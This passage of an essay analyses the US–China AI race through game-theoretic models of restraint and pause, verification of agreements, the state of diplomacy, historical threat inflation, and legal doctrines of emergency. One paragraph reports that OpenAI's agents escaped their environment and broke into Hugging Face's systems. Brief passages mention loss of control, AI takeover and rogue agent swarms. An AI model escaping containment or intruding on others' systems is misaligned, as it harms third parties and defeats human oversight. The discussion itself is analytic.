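Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing stops being the dominant choice at the third stage. It is no longer strictly dominant there, but it still never does worse than restraint, since it ties if the other side holds back and does better if the other side races. Restraint becomes the better choice only at the fourth stage, and only if the other side is more than one-third likely to hold back. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how much good cooperation would do, which sceptics doubt. The paper could have relied less on the benefits of cooperation if it had also counted the dangers of racing when only one state races, since one reckless developer can lose control of its system on its own.

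Their better point is that a state's own conduct changes q. A country that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join, and may then mistake the rival's response for proof that the race was inevitable. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no government can be certain of that.

### Losing control in a hurry

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that starts a race could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. At most one state can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. They doubt that either power would attack the other over research that looks harmless, but they expect a race to make crises more dangerous. Governments can count missiles but have no good way to measure AI capability, so both sides might enter a confrontation believing they would win. A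 state that felt it was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the two countries could already end up fighting.

Earlier arms races did not carry the danger of losing control of AI. Developers can build a powerful system faster if they do not have to make it safe, and the least careful of them may decide how much risk everyone bears. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that AI that seeks power for itself would emerge by 2043.

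Faster development also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous to release or develop further, and these are of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping.

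These worries became more concrete in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its work on new models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

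Supporters of racing reply that a lead would give the leader time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead during the most dangerous period and spend the months on alignment. But if racing squeezes four years of progress into two, using a 12-month lead this way would restore half the lost time. Restoring all of it would take a 24-month lead, the most that Anthropic thinks the United States could achieve. Aschenbrenner could answer that time near the end is worth more, because researchers could then study the systems that matter and use them as assistants. That is plausible, but only if the leader does stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about alignment. They add that Aschenbrenner has to assume China would let the United States reach that point without attacking.

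Alignment would not remove all the danger either. Of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, it directly addresses only a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. Someone could still use obedient AI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, and rapid change could overwhelm institutions or lead people to hand more and more decisions to machines.

### When would a moratorium pay?

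In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate when a selfish state would agree to pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

In their model, each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses does not give up superintelligence. It goes more slowly and, if it gets there first, builds it with no risk of catastrophe. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both sides equally. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and catastrophe is worth −C. If W is 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing. A state whose rival is pausing will pause too if

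C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1,

where P is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A second formula gives the higher value of C at which a state would pause even against a rival that races. Together they produce four "strategic worlds". The table applies the formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

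| World | Stable outcome | Evenly matched states | Leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Here C is the gap in value between losing and catastrophe, divided by the gap between winning and losing. Someone who thinks being dominated is as bad as extinction sets C at 0 and races in every case. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as far below losing as winning is above it sets C at 10 and pauses in every case. People who disagree about racing may therefore be disagreeing about how bad it would be to lose, even when they seem to be arguing about China's intentions.

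A large lead makes the leader readier to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but makes the follower less willing. When the states are evenly matched, each will join a pause once C reaches 1.6. A follower with only a 12 per cent chance of winning holds out until C reaches 3.6, because it still expects to lose everything when the pause ends. This is a problem for any American plan to slow down while keeping China well behind. One remedy is to make defeat less terrible. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, evenly matched states would join a pause at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Credible promises to share the benefits of AI and leave other countries alone would therefore make a pause easier to agree on.

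The results depend on some convenient assumptions. The model assumes that a pause removes all risk, which no real pause would do, so it is too favourable to restraint. But it also assumes that a racing state takes the same care whatever its rival does, so between evenly matched states the risk of catastrophe rises only from about 12 per cent when one races to 15 per cent when both do. If competition makes developers more careless, the model is too favourable to joining a race. The 15 per cent figure is loosely based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave very bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments now see losing control as more harmful than they once did, but their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that Washington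 or Beijing puts C anywhere near the level at which it would pause.

### Could either side check?

A pause doesn't help a state if its rival signs the agreement and keeps working in secret. Anthropic would like the option of a pause but takes this objection seriously. According to Philstar (2026), it said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that leading companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. If one company stopped alone, its rivals would move ahead.

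Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. This balance is easiest to strike when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the rest of the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see and nobody would yet be using the product.

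That was easier to believe in 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios said was hailed as a leap towards artificial general intelligence. It improved at science, coding, cybersecurity and office work all at once. If superintelligence comes from the same line of products, inspectors can't separate the dangerous project from ordinary business. A treaty would have to limit the largest training runs whatever their purpose, and companies would lose money as a result.

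Better algorithms will also let developers use smaller, less visible data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. So verification might work for some years and then fail, but those years would still be valuable if researchers used them well.

Inspection does not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman illustrate a trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for both racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, restraint is best if the other side is more than one-ninth likely to hold back. Inspection can even help in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier version, racing alone is worth 5. If an honest state starts racing as soon as it catches its rival, and inspectors catch cheats early with probability v, cheating is worth 5 − 3v. Honesty is worth 4, so honesty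 is the better choice once v exceeds one-third.

But inspectors have to catch cheating quickly. If they found it only after it had produced a lead worth 4.5, cheating would still be worthwhile, even if detection were certain. An abrupt takeoff, in which a few weeks might be enough to gain such a lead, would therefore be much harder to police than steady progress. Penalties such as severe economic sanctions could make cheating less attractive, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few people have worked out what would be strong enough.

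### What has anyone agreed to?

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI. The two governments had held none for two years, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The delegations at the last meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, were mismatched, with the Americans bringing technical experts and the Chinese bringing political and foreign policy officials (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

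In September the US and China announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from each side, except that the White House now calls AI "super intelligence". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These arrangements could stop an accident from turning into a war, but in the quoted statements neither government promises to slow down, limit any system or admit inspectors.

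The talks in November added little that anyone could enforce. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

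Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow up. A participant in long-running unofficial talks told Brookings that the talks rest on mutual interest, because the governments do not trust each other. Mutual interest can be enough, since states in a trust dilemma need only believe that the other side has its own reasons to hold back.

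Companies have made somewhat more definite commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in December. Auditors may catch careless work, but the accord is voluntary and does not cover Chinese companies. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, without setting deadlines or common limits on risk.

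Amodei's proposal goes further than any of these, but it binds nobody until governments or companies adopt it. Its three steps are placing evaluators inside companies, coordinating among democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian states. Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than halt it, so that prevention has time to keep up, and he writes that progress "will still seem fast." He also warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

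No agreement yet exists that would let the United States stop and be confident that China had stopped too. A supporter of racing can fairly say that a government must choose among the options it has. But the two governments resumed official talks only this year. The United States has barely tried to negotiate, so it cannot yet claim that negotiation has failed.

Washington also has options that do not depend on Beijing. American laboratories put much of the pressure on one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they fear losing ground to China if they slow down, but also that about 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Congress could end the contest between American companies by applying the same rules to all of them, at some cost to investors. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,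 Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July employees of those companies asked Washington to help prepare a plan for slowing down. If the American lead is about seven months, such rules could delay American companies by a few months for testing without putting China in front, so the government could not claim that Chinese competition forced it to skip that testing.

The United States could also give away its safety research. During the Cold War it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet bomb that was stolen or detonated by accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues propose treating alignment methods the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Some methods might also make Chinese AI more useful and so narrow the American lead. But sharing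 alignment methods needs no treaty or inspectors, and it would make the United States safer even if China never slowed down.

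## How governments have overestimated threats

Whether China would hold back if the United States did depends on China's aims, which American officials have to estimate from outside. Governments made similar estimates about earlier weapons, and historians can now check many of them. Fears of a German atomic bomb, Soviet leads in bombers and missiles, and Iraqi weapons of mass destruction all proved false or greatly exaggerated. Governments underestimated other threats.

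### The German atomic bomb

In 1942 American scientists believed that Germany was ahead of them in the race for an atomic bomb. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) reports that their estimates of the German lead ranged from six months to two years. They knew that Germany had superb physicists, strong industry and a dictator who would pay for such a weapon, but they had almost no evidence about its bomb project. In September 1944 a Belgian mining company seemed to confirm their fear when it revealed that it had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany during the occupation.

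The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, and they never built anything like the Manhattan Project. The Federation of American Scientists says that British scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, but that the Americans did not accept this when the British told them. The Americans found out for themselves only after 25 November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists following the Allied armies, reached Strasbourg. Letters and papers there showed that as late as August 1944 the Germans had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed almost two years earlier. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, thought the Germans had got about as far as the United States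 had in 1940.

The false belief could have led to many deaths. As Houghton recounts, General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked the government's senior science adviser, Vannevar Bush, whether the Allies should speed up their attack on Germany, and accept heavier casualties, to finish before Hitler had a bomb. Bush had seen the Strasbourg results and said the Allies could take another two years if they needed to. That December an American agent, Moe Berg, took a pistol to a lecture by the physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich, with orders to kill him if Berg became convinced that the Germans were close to a bomb. Berg could not follow the physics, but a conversation after dinner persuaded him that Heisenberg was no threat.

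The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He left Los Alamos once it was clear that Hitler would not have one, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that most of his colleagues had no moral doubts. Of those who did, some stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. The head of intelligence forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he learned these motives from conversations before he announced his decision and long afterwards. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the usual story of Rotblat's departure is too simple, and notes that it became public only when Rotblat wrote about it in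 1985.

The Alsos mission also continued. In January 1945 it received more staff and its own equipment, and it turned to keeping German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands. Given the evidence available in 1942, fear of a German bomb was a good reason to start the Manhattan Project. That fear no longer justified continuing the project by the end of 1944, but the project had acquired other purposes.

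### Bombers, missiles and Iraq

Ten new Bison bombers flew past the stands at an air show near Moscow in July 1955, then apparently circled back with eight more, so Western observers counted 28. American analysts used such sightings and guesses about factory space to project that the Soviet Union might have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. That July, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine bomber bases in the western Soviet Union and found no Bisons at any of them. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers of all types, far fewer than the United States.

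Alarm about missiles followed almost at once. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies could see the missile tests but not the factories or most possible launch sites, so they estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build if they tried hard.

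| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles, as estimated | Launchers in service |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 by 1961 or 1962 | 4 to 6 in 1961, a few dozen in 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 | 4 to 6 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 at that time | 4 to 6 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time | 4 to 6 |

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, as the first American spy satellites were beginning to disprove it. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was huge and slow to fuel, and Moscow had chosen to wait for a better one. In October 1961, Kennedy's own officials told the public that the United States was well ahead. His administration still pursued a buildup that reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

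In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The evidence included aluminium tubes that some analysts thought were for enriching uranium, though experts at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. It also included a defector's account of mobile germ laboratories. American intelligence had not questioned him directly, and he had made the story up. United Nations inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in the months before the invasion of March 2003 without finding the weapons. In autumn 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq still had some old munitions, and Saddam Hussein hoped to restart his weapons programmes one day.

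### Threats that governments missed

These cases are famous because the alarms were false, so they can't show how often alarms are false in general. The same American intelligence services also missed real dangers. According to the CIA's history of the episode, its analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. They last repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. They had warned that such estimates were at best educated guesses, but even their earliest date was too late. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the first Soviet thermonuclear test surprised the Americans again in August 1953.

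Houghton shows that Americans misjudged both the German and Soviet atomic projects partly because they lacked direct evidence and relied on the general reputation of each country's science. They admired German physicists and expected a German bomb soon. Many thought Soviet science was backward, and General Groves of the Manhattan Project believed Soviet industry would need 20 years to build a bomb. Some even took Germany's failure as proof that a dictatorship could not build one quickly. American officials could make both errors about Chinese AI if they dismiss the Chinese as imitators at one time and assume they have a secret crash programme at another.

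Britain underestimated how fast Nazi Germany would rearm. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that Britain would keep a comfortable lead in the air, and the following May he admitted that he had been "completely wrong" about the future. British planners then overestimated the threat. By 1937 they feared that 60 days of German bombing could kill 600,000 people, about ten times the number of British civilians that bombing killed in the whole of the Second World War.

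Governments often overcorrect after misjudging a threat. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 shocked American analysts and made them readier to believe high estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles. After the missile gap turned out not to exist, the Pentagon usually forecast too few Soviet missiles, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in the 1970s. In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than Western intelligence had thought, and a decade later analysts took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. A history of false alarms is therefore not a reason to assume that the next alarm is false.

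### Why alarms go wrong

*American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), edited by Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, defines threat inflation as an effort by elites to create more concern about a threat than disinterested analysis would justify. By that definition, the fear of a German bomb was not threat inflation, since the scientists believed the threat was real and mostly kept their fear secret. But honest analysts can overestimate a threat as much as dishonest politicians do.

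Worst-case planning is one way honest people overestimate threats. Suppose an analyst has to guess how many factories a rival has, how much each produces and what share of the output the rival will deploy. If she doubles her best guess at each step to be safe, her total will be eight times what her best guesses would give. Each assumption may look prudent, and a policymaker who sees only the total may take it for her best guess. She also has a personal reason to guess high, because missing an attack is more likely to end her career than raising a false alarm.

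Secrecy prevents others from correcting an overestimate. Eisenhower could not answer the politicians who accused him of letting the Soviet Union get ahead, because doing so would have revealed the U-2 flights. In 2002, most members of Congress had little chance to hear the government's experts disagree about Iraq's aluminum tubes.

Some institutions also benefit when a threat looks large. In the estimate of June 1961, the Air Force, which would receive most of the new American missiles, put the number of Soviet launchers at about 120. The Army and Navy, which were competing with it for money, thought there were only a few. They were right, but a low number also served their interests, and only photographs settled the dispute.

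Open debate is supposed to expose bad claims. In "Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas" (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asks why it failed to do so before the Iraq war. He points to the president's control of intelligence and authority in foreign affairs, to the fear that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to a press and an opposition party that put up little resistance. He also lists signs of inflation that an outsider can look for:

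- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible;
- worst-case answers to many questions that have little to do with one another;
- lower standards for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence;
- circular reasoning, as when Saddam's hostility proved that he had weapons and the weapons proved his hostility.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Nobody in this debate denies that China competes hard in AI, but they disagree about whether it is trying to build superintelligence first in order to dominate everyone else. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls this story "the most dangerous fiction" in a chapter of that title, and Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that most influential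 advisers in Beijing doubted that AGI was imminent, that China's leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-style project.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on "When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim about technology companies as power brokers. It points out that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is mostly about getting factories, offices and public services to use AI, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, though a serious national project would probably require it. The Chinese developer Zhipu had also raised only about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft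 alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Other statements suggest that there is a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they aim to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

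The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project also doesn't prove that China isn't racing. The American government has not centralised the country's computing power either, yet American companies are plainly racing. Chinese companies could do the same without an order from Beijing, and the Communist Party could take over their work later. In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) notes that Chinese law requires every company to help the intelligence services, and that the latest Five-Year Plan lists AI first among frontier technologies. He finds that at least seven Chinese developers make systems that threaten American security, for instance by helping with cyberattacks.

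But Remler thinks the talk of a race obscures the danger, because a Chinese system that can attack American networks is a threat even if an American system is better. His case therefore does not rest on a race to superintelligence. He adds that tracking who is ahead makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. His evidence supports testing Chinese models and strengthening American networks, but it does not show that China is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the racing argument requires.

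On the public evidence, China had no crash programme for superintelligence in the spring of 2026. Public documents would not necessarily reveal a secret one, and the Soviet Union hid its atomic bomb project well enough that American analysts misjudged it in 1949. An AI project would be harder to hide, though, because China is so short of advanced chips that its own companies would notice if the state took a large share. Beijing could also change its mind quickly. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that China is certainly racing, but not to guarantee that it won't.

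### Who gains from talk of a race

American companies have warned for years of a race with China, often while asking for money or favorable policies. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests, arguing that it would help China take the lead. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

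People also use the slogan of "beating China" to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to win by denying China advanced chips, while Nvidia, which sells them, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If the same phrase can justify both selling the chips and banning their sale, it gives officials little guidance about what the danger is.

The companies' warnings may be sincere and correct even if the companies profit from them. But Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats when they had privileged information and something to gain. Outsiders cannot inspect the best American models, let alone the Chinese ones, so they depend on these companies for much of what they know. Critics of the race story have financial backers too. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, is Transformer's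 main funder and also paid for Remler's report.

Political opposition has also been weak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that "we want to win against China". Kaufmann describes much the same thing in 2002, when few leading Democrats questioned the threat from Iraq. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 made the debate livelier, but they mostly concern the dangers of AI itself. Amodei, who led those calls, still thinks a Chinese lead would be a disaster.

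### How a false belief can create a race

The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German programme that barely existed, and it helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union. American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission to keep Germany behind. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed this, guessed that the subject had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

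Something similar could happen with AI. In the first line of a plan published in the summer of 2025, the White House said that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls drive a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan. A country that pushes ahead also often helps its competitors directly because, as Lawfare points out, they quickly copy advances in AI.

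In the trust dilemma set out earlier, a state does better by holding back only if its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose the true chance that China would hold back is 60 per cent, but American officials, relying on worst-case estimates, put it at 40. They race, China races in response, and their estimate seems to have been right. Photographs eventually exposed the overestimate of Soviet bombers because the number of bombers on Soviet airfields did not depend on the estimate. But overestimating a rival's ambition can provoke the rival to race, after which observing its behaviour will not reveal the original mistake.

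### How many false alarms are too many?

An argument from emergency does not need certainty. How often it may be wrong depends on what acting would cost when the alarm is false. Let p be the chance that China really is racing for dominance, and r the amount by which American racing would then lower the chance of Chinese domination. Racing also adds some risk of an AI catastrophe whether or not the alarm is true. With D, C and k as in the test for lesser evils, racing passes only if

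p × r × D ≥ k × (added risk of catastrophe) × C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that domination would be as bad as the catastrophe, k is 3, and racing adds three percentage points of risk. If racing would lower the chance of domination by 20 points, p must be at least 0.45, so the alarm may be false up to 55 per cent of the time. If racing would lower it by only 10 points, p must be at least 0.9. If domination is also only half as bad as the catastrophe, the argument for racing fails even when the alarm is certain to be true.

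Governments can accept far more error when a measure is cheap and reversible. A government that strengthens its networks against a Chinese attack that never comes has wasted some money. Suppose instead that a strike on a data centre would do a hundredth of the harm it aimed to prevent, and would prevent half of that harm if the threat were real. With k at 3, the strike would pass at a p of only 0.06. A government that followed this rule could bomb 94 harmless data centres for every six dangerous ones. Few people would accept that record, and the calculation also leaves out the war that any of those strikes might start. Anyone who rejects it has to set k much higher for deliberate killing, or require strong evidence however large the danger.

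Nobody knows how reliable alarms about AI are, but their reliability depends partly on how often analysts flag harmless programmes. Suppose one feared programme in five is a real threat, and analysts raise the alarm over 90 per cent of the real threats and 30 per cent of the harmless programmes. Of every 100 programmes, they would flag 18 real threats and 24 harmless programmes, so an alarm would be correct only 43 per cent of the time, just short of the 45 per cent needed in the first example. If better scrutiny halved the false alarms, an alarm would be correct 60 per cent of the time, and the same argument for racing would meet that threshold. Officials who are sure that the danger from China is real therefore have the most to gain from letting sceptics examine their evidence.

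## Who may judge that an emergency exists

In August 2023 President Joe Biden declared a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. His order named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The declaration gave him the power to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on these technologies. The emergency was self-judged, because the president who declared it also gained power from it. Limits on investment do little harm if that judgement is wrong. But a president who wanted to waive safety tests or sabotage a Chinese laboratory could declare an emergency in the same way by claiming that China was months from superintelligence, and most of the evidence would be secret.

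John Locke made the classic objection to people judging their own cases in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He wrote that this is unreasonable because self-love makes them favour themselves and their friends, while passion and revenge lead them to punish others too harshly. He thought people set up governments largely to escape this problem, but he saw that governments have no common judge above them. He also allowed rulers a "prerogative" to act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law, such as by pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. He thought no judge on earth could settle a disagreement between a ruler and the people about whether such an act was justified. His principle explains what is wrong with a state judging its own emergency, but does not provide a better judge between states.

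The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no law can list in advance every emergency or everything an emergency may require. Someone must therefore decide when the ordinary rules stop applying. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote, meaning that whoever makes this decision holds supreme power.

Schmitt was right that no list can be complete, but it does not follow that the person who declares an emergency must also be the one who gains power from it. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, describes how the Roman Republic kept the two apart. The Senate could propose a dictator, and one of the two consuls would then appoint him, but a consul could not choose himself. The dictator served for at most six months and had no authority to start an offensive war. Rome had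 about ninety dictators in three centuries, and none of them broke the time limit. (Sulla and Caesar later took the title without it.)

### Pleading necessity

States also plead emergencies against one another, and international lawyers have tried to say when the plea should succeed. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that the UN General Assembly elects, set out the conditions in 2001 in Article 25 of its rules on state responsibility. A state that breaks an international obligation may plead necessity only if:

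- it is protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- breaking the obligation is the only way to do so;
- the breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation itself does not rule out the plea;
- the state did not contribute to the situation.

A country's independence is an essential interest, but a racing state would struggle to meet the other conditions for pleading necessity. The plea fails if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive one, and cooperation with other states counts as an alternative. A state that cut safety work would endanger the whole international community, and one that had substantially sped up the race would have contributed to the situation. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression. In 1914 the German chancellor defended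 the invasion of Belgium to parliament by saying that necessity knows no law, and the Commission wanted to prevent that kind of abuse. A government that bombed data centres would have to claim self-defence instead. At most, necessity might cover milder acts, such as breaking a trade commitment.

The plea is most persuasive when the danger is obvious. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other attempts to deal with the spill failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested.

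Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, but in 1989 it stopped work and then abandoned its share of the project. It said the dams threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wildlife of the river's floodplain. In the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case in 1997, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, held that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions.

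The judges then examined most of the conditions themselves, leaving very little to Hungary's discretion. They readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found that Hungary had shown only that the danger was uncertain. A committee of Hungary's Academy of Sciences had written in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the works at Gabčíkovo were finished. Hungary could also have put gravel back into the riverbed or treated river water for Budapest. And it had helped create the situation by asking in 1989 for the work to be sped up, then stopping it three months later. The court did not decide whose ecological studies were better, because Hungary would have lost in either case.

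A supporter of racing could still use the part of the judgment where the court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if the evidence shows it is certain and inevitable. This fits the argument that the last chance to stop a rival may come long before the rival does any harm. But the government would have to show that the harm was inevitable, and a report that China was months from superintelligence would not show that China would then dominate anyone.

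### Survival and security exceptions

The same court was less definite in 1996, when the General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges split seven to seven on the central point, and the court's president cast the deciding vote, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. They concluded that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with "the very survival of a State" at stake.

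In this opinion, the court reviewed a general rule rather than a particular government's claim. It did not say who decides whether a state's survival is at stake, but leaving that question open did not give states permission to decide it themselves. Three of the seven dissenting judges thought nuclear weapons unlawful in every case. The court's exceptional case resembles Walzer's supreme emergency, but it involves self-defence, and a rival does not attack anyone by training a powerful model.

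Trade law applies more directly to measures such as chip controls. Under the main world trade agreement, a country may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or other "emergency in international relations". In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian freight crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia argued that no WTO panel could review its security claims, and the United States agreed.

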